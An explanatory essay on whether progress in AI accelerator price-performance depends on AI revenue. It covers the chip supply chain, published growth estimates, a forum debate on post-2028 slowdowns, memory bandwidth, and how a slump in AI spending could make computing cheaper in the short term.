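# Whether progress in AI chips depends on AI revenue

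## How AI chips are made, improved and paid for

AI accelerators are chips built or adapted for training and running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). New generations have generally performed more floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s, the usual measure of a chip's speed) for each dollar of purchase price. This ratio is called price-performance, and its rise is one reason AI developers can afford far more computing than they could a few years ago. AI customers now supply much of the money for chip design, factories and memory. An AI slump, in which spending on AI chips and data centres falls or stops growing for several years, would take away some of that money. People who follow the industry disagree about how much this would slow technical progress.

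Investors worried about such a slump in the autumn of 2026. The PHLX Semiconductor Index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). It fell 6.4% on 4 December alone, which left it 36% below its June record. *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026) linked the fall to reports of flat revenue at OpenAI. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (Reuters, 2026) attributed the 5 November rout to worries about financing, data centre delays and the returns on AI spending.

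### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs Blackwell, the accelerator that cloud companies installed in large numbers in 2025 and 2026, but owns no factory that could make it. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that manufactures chips other firms have designed), prints the design onto silicon wafers and cuts each wafer into separate chips, or dies. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML, a Dutch company, sells. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. TSMC then joins two processor dies and eight memory stacks into a single unit. Server makers mount 72 of these units in a rack and ship it to a data centre.

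Google's TPUs are made in nearly the same way. Google designs them with partners, mainly Broadcom, and runs most of them in its own data centres, so it is both designer and customer.

Money travels the opposite way. People and businesses pay AI developers such as OpenAI, which rent computing from cloud companies, which buy racks. Nvidia uses its revenue from those racks to pay TSMC and the memory makers, which pay ASML and other equipment suppliers. Ehsan explains that weak sales at one large AI developer can therefore drag down the whole chip sector. But much of the money at the top of the chain still comes from lenders, shareholders and the profits of older businesses such as search and advertising, so a slump could begin with financing even while AI use kept growing. Reuters reported that the cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, hit a record on 5 November.

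Only a fraction of what a data centre's owner spends reaches the firms that make transistors smaller. In the comments under his LessWrong post *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov cites a rough industry estimate that a data centre drawing one gigawatt of power costs about $50 billion. Computing equipment accounts for $34 billion of this, including $22 billion for Nvidia's products. Out of that $22 billion, Nvidia pays its suppliers, funds its own research and keeps a large profit.

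### How chips improve

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch, and a Blackwell unit contains about 200 billion of them. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year. He later changed this to every two years. The economist Kenneth Flamm notes that modified versions of the prediction, known as "Moore's law", became shorthand for progress in chip manufacturing generally. The law was about the number of transistors, not their cost. Doubling the transistors on a square millimetre of silicon halves the cost of each one only if the square millimetre costs the same to make, and the newest wafers cost much more than earlier ones.

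Manufacturers deliver the improvement in steps called nodes, which are generations of manufacturing technology, each with its own transistor design, materials and wiring rules. Node names, such as TSMC's N3 and N2 or the planned A14, come from a physical measurement in nanometres but no longer correspond to one. The newest one or two nodes in volume production are called the leading edge. Compared with the N3 generation, TSMC advertises that N2 offers 15% more speed at the same power, or 30% less power at the same speed, and fits a little over 1.15 times as many transistors in a given area, which is far short of a doubling. Few firms try to produce leading-edge nodes. When TSMC presented N2 at a major industry conference, the research firm SemiAnalysis named Intel, Samsung and the Japanese newcomer Rapidus as the makers of competing nodes, and said their near-silence there might mean those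 nodes were immature.

Shrinking has also slipped behind schedule. An industry roadmap once expected the half-pitch, half the distance between neighbouring lines in a chip's finest pattern, to reach 8 nanometres in 2028. It now gives 2033, according to *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a review of old forecasts about computing hardware. According to the roadmap, cleverer layouts and advanced packaging have made shrinking less necessary. The review finds the slip more reminiscent of the repeated delays to EUV, though both explanations could be true.

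Advanced packaging joins several chips and memory stacks into one unit. In TSMC's main version, CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), the chips sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon whose wiring is much denser than a circuit board's. Designers need advanced packaging partly because a lithography machine can expose only about 8 square centimetres at once, so a larger processor has to be made from several chips. An accelerator's arithmetic units also sit idle when they have to wait for data, and packaging lets designers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor and link the two through thousands of short parallel connections. HBM raises bandwidth, the volume of data delivered per second, but doesn't reduce latency, the wait before the first data arrives. The computer scientist John Hennessy stresses this limit in a set of lecture slides. He lists stacking chips on top of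 one another as a future route, and names cooling, connection density and manufacturing yield as the obstacles.

When a buyer gets more computing per dollar, the gain may have come from Nvidia's designers, TSMC's process engineers, a memory maker or ASML. Each has its own budget, and some of these budgets depend more on AI revenue than others.

### Research spending and capital spending

Chip companies' research spending pays engineers to develop the next generation of technology, such as a new transistor, memory stack or accelerator design. Their capital spending pays for the buildings, clean rooms and machines needed to manufacture a generation that already works. Kumar (2025), in *AI helped save the chip industry*, puts the cost of a new manufacturing process at billions of dollars and the cost of a new plant at tens of billions.

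Cutting capital spending has different effects from cutting research. If TSMC cancels a factory, there are fewer advanced chips two or three years later, but their quality is unchanged. If TSMC halves its research team, supply is unaffected for years and then the next node arrives late. The two kinds of spending overlap somewhat. Engineers learn to raise the yield (the share of working chips on a wafer) by running a node at high volume, so operating a factory also improves the technology. Equipment makers also fund their research from sales of machines, so one firm's capital spending pays for another firm's research.

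All of this is slow:

- A new accelerator usually takes two to four years from specification to volume shipment. Google managed its first TPU in 15 months, which was exceptionally quick. Nvidia brings out new products about once a year only because several teams work on overlapping designs.
- A node takes longer. TSMC announced in 2019 that it had begun research on N2, and volume production started at the end of 2025.
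- For factories, the research group Epoch AI estimates about two years for a major upgrade of an existing plant, including 12 to 18 months' wait for ASML's machines, and four to five years for a new leading-edge plant built from scratch.

A slump that began in 2027 could hardly worsen the accelerators on sale in 2028, because firms would already have paid for most of the work behind them. The same delay means that the surge of AI money since 2023 has probably not yet had its full effect on the technology.

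### The argument for dependence

The claim that progress in AI chips depends on AI revenue breaks down into five premises.

1. AI customers pay for a large part of the frontier, meaning leading-edge nodes, HBM and advanced packaging.
2. An AI slump would cut that income substantially.
3. Firms that lost the income would cut research and factory investment.
4. Less investment would slow the advance of the technology.
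5. Slower technology would slow the growth of price-performance.

Together, the five premises imply only that a slump would slow progress somewhat. The size of the effect depends on how much of the fall in revenue carries through each step. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI customers supply half of a firm's income and cut their orders by 40%. The firm's income falls by 20%, but it shields its research and cuts it by only 10%. If the pace of improvement is proportional to research, a technology that was improving by 30% a year now improves by 27%. For progress to nearly stop, the numbers would have to be much higher at several of the steps, or the fourth premise would have to be different.

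Progress in AI chips could depend on research spending in a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, the level of spending sets the pace, so a flat budget is enough for steady progress. In the stronger sense, each improvement is harder than the last, so steady progress needs a growing budget and a flat one leads to a slowdown. If the stronger sense is right, a slump in AI revenue could slow progress by stopping research budgets from growing, even if no firm cut them.

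The second premise also covers a shortage of data centres. Chips with nowhere to be installed earn their makers nothing, even if demand for AI is strong. In the November sell-off, investors feared in part that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction. Reuters reported an estimate by UBS analysts that pauses could put at risk about 30% of the capacity the United States was due to add in 2028.

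### Kumar's essay and the exchange under Nesov's post

Rakesh Kumar, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, argued in Fortune in July 2025 that progress in AI chips depends on AI revenue. He wrote that manufacturing was becoming more expensive while performance gains shrank, and that customers outside AI were reluctant to pay more for chips because the complex technology in AI processors does little for other products. In his view, AI had delayed the problem, and without it the business would become unsustainable unless the industry found another reason for people to fund advanced chipmaking.

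Kumar also thought in mid-2025 that AI might already be stalling, and pointed to paused data-centre projects and reports of reduced GPU orders. That view has held up poorly, since by Ehsan's figures the chip index roughly doubled in the first half of 2026 and, even after the autumn's losses, was about a third above its level at the start of the year. The argument about costs does not depend on the timing. It is weakened, however, by the lack of any figure for how much of the frontier is funded by AI, and by the fact that phone makers were buying the first output of new TSMC nodes well before AI customers mattered much. Kumar also holds that the industry could lower its costs through shared research and wider use of packaging, so "unsustainable" is a warning about its current practices.

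The exchange under Nesov's post of 1 May 2025 is narrower and more useful for the fourth premise. Nesov argues that spending on the largest training systems cannot keep multiplying much beyond 2028 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Nesov considers a $140 billion system in 2028 just about plausible, but not a $770 billion one in 2030. Once budgets stop growing, computing power grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, which Nesov puts at about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years.

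Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, asked why the 1.4 should hold. Todd guessed that steady gains in hardware need exponentially growing research budgets and researcher hours. On that guess, if total spending on chips levels off, so does research at Nvidia and its peers, and "hardware efficiency gains drop to near zero". This is the most extreme form of the stronger reading of the fourth premise, and Todd offered it as a question rather than a result.

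Nesov answered that the trend is "an anchor, something concrete to adjust predictions around", and that it can be used without much confidence in it. Price-performance had kept improving after the growth in transistors per die mostly stopped, and it had been hard at any given time to predict what would keep it going. Nesov accepted that a stall would make the slowdown after 2030 worse, but doubted that spending would go completely flat, because wider adoption of AI would sustain some growth for years. When Todd pressed the point that hardware progress ought to depend on total investment, Nesov replied that the effects of the current boom had not yet appeared, and that if investment had not visibly driven the trend so far, it need not start doing so now.

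The commenter romeo, who helped write the forecasting scenario AI 2027, arrived at much the same rate as Nesov by adding up the effects of slower but continuing gains in transistor density, cheaper manufacturing and a gradual fall in Nvidia's profit margin. Todd objected that the density gains came from exponentially rising investment, most of which would in future come through AI chips. Todd then conceded that phones and other products might pay for enough research to sustain the gains.

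Nesov anchors on the long trend, but that trend comes from decades in which the industry's research spending mostly rose, so its persistence is weak evidence of what happens when spending stops rising. Todd infers almost no progress from a flat research budget without estimating how much progress a flat budget would produce.

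## What price-performance measures and what has driven it

Nesov's rate of 1.4-fold a year is one of several published estimates of how fast the price-performance of AI computing improves. Most of them lie between 30% and 50% a year. Over ten years, 30% annual growth multiplies price-performance by 14, and 50% multiplies it by 58. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the estimates count.

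### What goes into the ratio

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) calculates price-performance by dividing a GPU's theoretical peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic by its inflation-adjusted purchase price. Other analysts use a different number format, measure of speed or type of price, and get a different result for the same chip.

The format is the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 uses 16, and so on down to FP8 and FP4. Shorter formats are less accurate, but they need smaller circuits and less memory traffic, and AI models tolerate the lost accuracy fairly well. In Epoch AI's hardware data, Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, peaks at 67 trillion FLOP/s in FP32 and 990 trillion in FP16. The FP16 figure comes from Tensor Cores, circuits that do nothing but multiply matrices, which is most of the work in an AI model. At the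 roughly $30,000 that buyers paid in 2023, the same chip delivers either 2.2 billion or 33 billion FLOP/s per dollar. Each further halving of the format usually doubles the speed again, according to Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*

Peak speed is the speed a chip would reach with every arithmetic unit busy and its clock at boost speed, which it can hold only briefly before it overheats. Real work is slower, and Nesov assumes that training runs achieve 40% of peak. For inference, which means running a finished model for users, the share of peak achieved depends heavily on software. The Decoder reported that in one round of the MLPerf industry benchmark, Nvidia doubled its throughput through software alone.

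The measured gain in price-performance can differ several-fold depending on whether it is based on peak or achieved speed. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX* reports that Nvidia's B300, a 2025 chip, delivered 12 times the performance per dollar of the H100 on a long agent task. On Epoch AI's measure, which uses peak speeds, the closely related GB300 delivers 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar. However, the B300 ran in FP4 and the H100 in FP8, and SemiAnalysis warns that its comparison is not a controlled test of the chips.

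Chip prices are harder to establish than chip speeds. Nvidia typically publishes no retail price for its best data-centre chips, and large customers negotiate their own deals. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to drop about a third of their chips from the per-dollar analysis, and Epoch AI fills gaps in its hardware dataset from news coverage and price archives. Launch prices also don't reflect later changes. Epoch AI reports that the H100's price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. But The Signal (2026), a newsletter, relayed a report in The Information that the price of Nvidia's 72-GPU rack systems was rising by about 17% in August 2026, to about $8 million. A rise of that size cancels nearly five months of price-performance improvement at 49% a year.

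Buyers also pay for servers, networking and buildings. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov puts the full cost of building a training system at about $45,000 per H100 and $55,000 per GB200, the Blackwell unit that Nvidia sells in racks. The GB200 is 2.5 times as fast in FP16, so a dollar spent on the whole system buys about twice the speed. Nesov spreads this gain over the two years between the training systems of 2024 and 2026 and gets a 1.42-fold improvement per year. System cost is closer to total cost of ownership than chip price is, but it leaves out electricity.

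These ratios don't measure the price of getting a given result from AI. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, but better algorithms and market forces contribute to that decline along with hardware.

### Published growth rates

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. They estimated the annual growth of each measure by regressing its logarithm on the year. FP16 speed rose 62% a year and launch prices rose 15%, so FP16 speed per dollar rose 41% a year. FP32 speed per dollar rose 31% a year. Prices are in nominal dollars, and adjusting for inflation would add two or three percentage points to the annual gains per dollar.

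The 41% partly reflects hardware changes that cannot be repeated. Nvidia's GPUs had no FP16 hardware before 2016, so the study uses FP32 speed for those earlier chips. FP16 circuits, introduced in 2016, and Tensor Cores, introduced in 2017, then raised FP16 speed roughly tenfold.

Epoch AI made an earlier estimate in 2022 from 470 AMD, Intel and Nvidia GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. FP32 speed per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, a growth rate of 33% a year. Among the 26 chips in the sample that researchers had used for notable machine-learning models, it doubled every 2.1 years, or 40% a year, close to the rate Nesov adopted. Epoch AI put more trust in the slower figure because the difference was not statistically significant and the faster one might only reflect laboratories moving to better GPUs over time.

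Epoch AI's current series instead adds up the speed of all the AI chips sold in each quarter since the start of 2023 and divides it by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. The series covers 24 chips, including Google's, Amazon's and Huawei's. It measures speed as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits, so a chip doesn't score higher if it does twice as many operations at half the bits. The fitted trend is 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave 49% as the headline rate in November 2026.

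| Estimate | Chips | Measure | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | FP32 speed per dollar | 33% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 GPUs used for machine learning | FP32 speed per dollar | 40% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | FP32 speed per dollar | 31% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | FP16 speed per dollar | 41% |
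| Epoch AI, current | 24 AI chips weighted by sales, 2023–2025 | Bit-operations per dollar | 49% |
| Huang's law, 2024 version | 5 Nvidia GPUs, 2016–2024 | Peak speed in the shortest format, price ignored | 138% |

The record covers only twelve quarters, and growth was uneven. Price-performance grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then by close to 100% a year as Blackwell chips took over. From the first quarter to the last, it rose 2.5-fold, or 40% a year. The fitted line is steeper because nearly all of the rise came between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, with little change before or after.

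The latest part of that rise also depends on a single design decision. The GB300, which accounted for more than half of all spending in the last quarter of 2025, is no faster than the GB200 in FP16, and its advantage in the series comes from FP4. FP4 normally runs twice as fast as FP8, and the bit-operations measure cancels that out. But Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that on the B300, FP4 runs about three times as fast as FP8. Counting the GB300 at its FP8 speed would lower the average for that quarter by nearly a fifth and reduce growth since early 2023 from 40% a year to about 30%. Whether that is the fairer figure depends on how much AI work ends up running in FP4.

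The older estimates for FP32 nearly agree. Baily and colleagues, whom Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise for leaving out Tensor Cores, found that the price of a given FP32 speed fell 24% a year, which is equivalent to a 32% yearly rise in speed per dollar. The larger disagreements are about AI-specific circuits. Del Sozzo and colleagues count Tensor Cores and ordinary arithmetic units together because the two compete for the same space on the chip. Epoch AI's trend for raw speed separates them, and so shows FP16 speed growing 36% a year, compared with 62% in Del Sozzo and colleagues' study. Counting them together seems better for measuring what an AI developer can buy, since nobody trains a large model on the ordinary units when Tensor Cores are available.

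A sales-weighted average of price-performance also changes when buyers switch chips. Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay to procure them, which excludes the kind of margin Nvidia charges. At those prices, Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, so a shift in spending from Nvidia to Google would raise the average even if no chip had improved.

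"Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, describes much faster progress than the other estimates. In an early version, GPUs improved 25-fold every five years. The version Nvidia presented in 2024 showed a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, from 19 trillion FLOP/s on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200. The P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers (FP16), while the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers (FP4) with sparsity, a feature that doubles peak speed if at least two of every four numbers are zero. The smaller format accounts for a factor of four and sparsity for a factor of two. The remaining gain of about 130-fold still includes the introduction of Tensor Cores and the decision to put two dies in one unit. The law also ignores price, and the newer chips cost several times as much. It fairly describes how Nvidia's best advertised number has grown, but extending it into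 the future assumes that formats can keep shrinking, which Del Sozzo and colleagues consider implausible.

### Three factors and the firms behind them

At a fixed number format, price-performance is the product of three things:

FLOP/s per dollar = (FLOP/s per transistor) × (transistors per area) × (area per dollar)

Price-performance depends on chip design, the density of the manufacturing process, and how much finished silicon a dollar buys.

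romeo's estimate under Nesov's post used this breakdown. With format and sparsity held constant, romeo thought that design had contributed about 1.1-fold a year and density about 1.25-fold. For the period to 2045, romeo expected density gains to slow to between 1.1- and 1.2-fold, so that design and density together would give about 1.25-fold. Another 1.1-fold from area per dollar brings the total to roughly 1.4. (Multiplying 1.1, 1.25 and 1.1 gives 1.5, but that combines past density with future prices.) These are one forecaster's rough estimates, though Nvidia's own chips allow a check on them. The dies below are all close to the largest that a lithography machine can expose, so the number of transistors on each is a fair stand-in for density. The speeds are from Epoch AI, and the transistor counts are Nvidia's.

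| Chip | Year | FP16 speed per die (trillion FLOP/s) | Transistors per die (billion) | FLOP/s per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 120 | 21 | 5,700 |
| H100 | 2022 | 990 | 80 | 12,400 |
| GB200 | 2024 | 1,250 | 104 | 12,000 |

Over the seven years, density grew 1.26-fold a year and speed per transistor 1.11-fold, almost exactly as romeo supposed. But all the gain in speed per transistor came before the H100. Between the H100 and Blackwell, speed per transistor fell slightly, and speed per die rose by only a quarter. Nvidia built both on versions of the same TSMC generation, so it had little extra density, and its designers put their effort into FP4 and linking chips together.

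Density growth may also have fallen below romeo's expected range of 10% to 20% a year. N2 is 1.15 times as dense as N3 and entered production about three years later, which comes to around 5% a year. One node isn't enough to establish a trend, but a slowdown would matter because density has been the largest of the three factors.

Processor area per dollar has been falling. Epoch AI puts the price of a GB300 at about 5.5 times the launch price of the P100 in 2016, after inflation. The GB300 has between two and three times as much processor silicon, so a dollar now buys roughly half as much of it, a decline of about 7% a year. Some of the extra money pays for memory, packaging and Nvidia's margin. romeo's third factor is therefore a forecast that this long decline will reverse. It combines a one-time fourfold gain from a smaller Nvidia margin with manufacturing savings of about 5% a year. Nesov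 doubted the manufacturing savings because each generation of wafers is more complicated to produce than the last.

Different companies do the research behind each factor:

- Speed per transistor is the work of chip designers such as Nvidia and Google.
- Density comes from TSMC and from equipment makers such as ASML.
- Area per dollar depends on TSMC and its suppliers too, through yield and the number of wafers that each machine can process in an hour, but it also depends on what every firm in the chain chooses to charge.

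The formula leaves out the work of memory makers and system builders, which buyers pay for and which shows up in achieved speed. Nvidia says that its GB300 rack serves up to 20 times as many AI agents per megawatt as its older H200, and credits part of the gain to the link that joins the rack's 72 GPUs. In FP16, each of those GPUs is only 2.5 times as fast as an H200. Nvidia's claim rests on a benchmark, described in Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), that replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Artificial Analysis also found a large lead for Blackwell and an advantage for rack-scale systems. Nvidia's figure is per megawatt and the company chose the comparison, so the gain per dollar could be quite different.

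Because of this split, the effect of a slump in AI revenue on progress would depend on which companies it hit. If it hit only Nvidia's research budget, it would threaten design and system-building but have little effect on density. A slump that hit TSMC and ASML would threaten density, which has accounted for most of the steady improvement in price-performance.

### Gains that come once

Some improvements can be repeated, at least for a while, but others can be made only once or a few times. Shorter number formats are the clearest example of the second kind. The industry has halved them three times, from 32 bits to 4, and two more halvings would reach a single bit. Models generally lose accuracy well before that. Sparsity doubled peak speed once. The V100's Tensor Cores are about four times as fast in FP16 as its ordinary units, and Nvidia can keep refining Tensor Cores but can't introduce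 them a second time.

Nvidia has also been taking chip space away from FP64, the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulations need, to make more room for Tensor Cores. The B300 has very few FP64 units left, so removing more would free little space.

Falling profit margins can also improve price-performance, but only up to a limit. Nesov estimates that removing all avoidable chip margins would cut the cost of a training system by at most 60%, which equals about 2.8 years of progress at 1.4-fold a year. Sustaining that rate afterwards would require other improvements.

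On romeo's numbers, growth without the margin gain is about 31% a year. Removing the design gains as well leaves only romeo's slower density gains and the 5% from manufacturing, which together give growth of 16% to 26%. If density keeps improving at N2's pace, growth is about 10%. These figures are crude, but they suggest that growth could fall well below 49% even if AI revenue held up, because the one-time gains had run out. A slowdown during a revenue slump could therefore be partly due to the end of those gains.

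Nesov raised a good objection to this kind of accounting in the comments to *Slowdown After 2028*. The long trend is probably built largely out of "one-time" factors, and people at different times notice different ones. An analyst in 2015 who had correctly listed every gain visible at the time might have left out Tensor Cores and predicted a slowdown that never came. So running out of the gains on today's list is weak evidence that progress will stop. But if future gains have to come from inventions that nobody has listed yet, somebody has to pay for the search, and the trend depends more on the return on that research than it would if firms were only following a known path to smaller transistors.

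### Why memory bandwidth may matter more

To produce each token, or piece of a word, a language model has to read its active weights from memory. It uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes, so serving a single user takes about one operation per byte. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Glossary* calls this ratio arithmetic intensity. The ratio determines whether computing speed or memory bandwidth limits performance. The H100 can perform 990 trillion FP16 operations a second but fetch only 3.35 trillion bytes, so it can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. With one user, its arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time.

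Operators get around this by serving many users together, so that the chip can use each weight it fetches for all of them. But the chip must also read the model's record of each user's conversation from memory separately, and long documents and long agent tasks make these records large. For that kind of work, a chip with twice the FLOP/s and the same bandwidth may be hardly any faster.

Del Sozzo and colleagues find that memory bandwidth per dollar rose only 5% to 8% a year, while FP16 speed per dollar rose 41%. At those rates, after a decade a dollar buys at most about twice as much bandwidth, but 30 times as much FP16 speed. HBM raised bandwidth sharply when Nvidia adopted it in 2016, but it also made the chips more expensive, so most of the gain disappears when bandwidth is measured per dollar.

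The most recent chips do better than that trend. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second for the H100, 4.8 for the H200 and 8 for the B200. From the H100 to the B200, bandwidth rose 2.4-fold and FP16 speed 2.2-fold. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, and Nvidia marketed it for its memory. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an investor's analysis, reports a case in which more bandwidth gave 1.9 times the throughput with no extra FLOP/s. Shorter number formats also help, because a 4-bit weight takes up a quarter of the bytes of a 16-bit one, but this is another one-time gain.

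Epoch AI has started to measure this directly with an index that adds memory and communication between chips to FLOP/s. By that index, total capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The usual measure has therefore understated recent progress in inference, although the long-run bandwidth trend suggested it would overstate it. More bandwidth won't remove every limit on inference speed. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* notes that memory latency has not improved from one GPU generation to the next, and that at very high speeds per user, delays in starting and coordinating work keep GPUs far below what their bandwidth would allow.

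Memory bandwidth depends on the memory makers and on TSMC's packaging. If memory limits AI work, a cut in research at those firms could make inference costs fall more slowly, even if Nvidia's design work continued as before. A measure based on FLOP/s per dollar would barely show this slowdown.

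## Why a slump would first make computing cheaper

A chip's price-performance can improve without any change to the chip, because its price can move separately from its cost, which is what the seller spends to make one more. Better technology lowers the cost of a given amount of computing, while a shortage raises the price and a glut lowers it. Accelerators have been scarce for most of the boom, so buyers now pay far more than cost. A slump could remove part of that excess within a year or two, but research cuts would take longer to affect products. Computing could therefore get cheaper unusually fast just as chipmakers were slowing their work on later generations.

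### What a buyer pays for

In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8%, meaning that the direct cost of its products took up about $25 of every $100 in revenue. Another $8 went on research, sales and administration, leaving $67 as operating profit. If Nvidia had sold the same products at half the price, it would still have covered all of these expenses and had more than $19 billion left.

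Nvidia's costs are the prices its suppliers charge, which include the suppliers' own profits. Epoch AI used company accounts, supplier filings and analysts' reports to estimate spending on components for AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

| Component | Share of cost, early 2024 | Share of cost, late 2025 | Widest range, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (HBM) | 52% | 63% | 54–73% |
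| Processor dies | 14% | 13% | 9–19% |
| Advanced packaging | 19% | 15% | 9–22% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% | 7–12% |

Total component spending rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Much of the rise in HBM spending came from quantity rather than price. Chipmakers sold more accelerators, and newer ones carry more memory, with 288 gigabytes on a B300 compared with 80 on an H100.

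If these shares hold for Nvidia, memory accounts for about $16 of each $100 a customer pays, and the processor dies for about $3. Both figures are probably a little high, since Nvidia's costs also include networking equipment and other server parts. Even so, most of the price is Nvidia's margin, and very little pays for the processor dies, whose shrinking transistors have driven much of the long-run improvement.

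The chip is also only part of the cost of a data centre. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Colette Kress put the company's potential revenue per gigawatt of data centre at $18 billion for the H100 generation, $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for its successor, Vera Rubin. The $40 billion includes networking and other processors besides the GPUs. Blackwell equipment makes up about half of the rough total of $50 billion that Nesov cited, so halving its price would make the whole data centre about a quarter cheaper.

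### Memory and wafer prices

HBM is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones, computers and servers, so the two compete for the same factories. As AI demand grew, memory makers prioritized HBM and server memory, which left less capacity for everything else. *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* (Han, 2026) described shortages in virtually every type of memory by June 2026.

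DRAM contract prices rose by about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in IT之家's *AI“吃内存”，DRAM四季度价格还要涨20%* (2026). Together, those rises multiplied the price by about 2.5. TrendForce forecasts another 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter, which would nearly triple the price in nine months. Manufacturing costs are very unlikely to have risen nearly that much, so most of the increase must be due to scarcity.

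TrendForce does not expect the price increases to reverse soon. Its forecasts for 2027, in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), compound to a further rise of 8% to 31%. It expects the newest type of HBM to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or $6,900 to $12,700 for 288 gigabytes.

Nvidia has absorbed some of its rising costs and passed on the rest. In August Kress spoke of "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and forecast that gross margin would fall to a low of 71% to 72% in the quarter ending in January 2027, then recover to 72% or 73% as Nvidia's price increases took effect. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) also links rising costs to the company's revised pricing for the coming fiscal year.

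Some estimates of memory's importance look too high. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that DRAM and flash storage will take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. But Nvidia's forecasts imply that its sales to those companies will equal about a quarter of their 2027 capital spending. Even counting the memory inside Nvidia's products only once, that would leave only about a tenth of the 2027 total for buildings, power equipment and all other chips.

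The shortage may also be changing chip designs. IT之家 relays a report that Nvidia is considering HBM stacks of 8 layers instead of 12 for its Rubin Ultra accelerator. Each GPU would have a third less memory, so the same supply of memory chips would be enough for 50% more GPUs. If the price also fell, FLOP/s per dollar would improve, but the chip would be worse for work that depends on memory.

TSMC has raised the price of its N3 wafers too, but this affects accelerator buyers much less. Processor dies are about 13% of component cost, so even a 20% rise in wafer prices would add less than 3% to that cost. If Nvidia raised its prices by only the added cost, they would rise by less than 1%. For the same reason, cheaper wafers would save buyers little in a slump.

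Memory prices could fall a long way, though perhaps not at once. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) explains that some long-term contracts for server memory keep prices within an agreed band. In 2026 these bands have held some prices below the market average. If the bands also have floors, they would delay the fall for buyers with such contracts.

### Rental prices and used accelerators

In mid-October 2026, an index of rental transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At the lower price, an H100 rented out around the clock would bring in about $24,000 a year before electricity and other expenses, close to the roughly $26,000 it cost to buy one in 2025. The H100 is a four-year-old design, and it can earn that much only when computing is scarce.

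Rents also held up during the autumn's fall in chip shares. In the last week of November, the H100, H200 and B200 all became more expensive to rent, while the B300's price fell 5.7% to $10.85 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). One week of prices is weak evidence, and these are "implied" prices that may not be comparable with the October index, but they don't suggest a general surplus.

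In a surplus, rents could fall much further than purchase prices. An owner who has already paid for an H100 does better to rent it out at any price above its running cost than to leave it idle. If the chip and its share of the server and cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power costs 11 cents an hour. Staff, maintenance and the building add to that, but the total is still far below the rent of $2.74 an hour. If the rent fell to $1, a dollar would buy 2.7 times as much computing on the same chip, which was designed before the boom began. That gain equals three years of progress at 1.4-fold a year.

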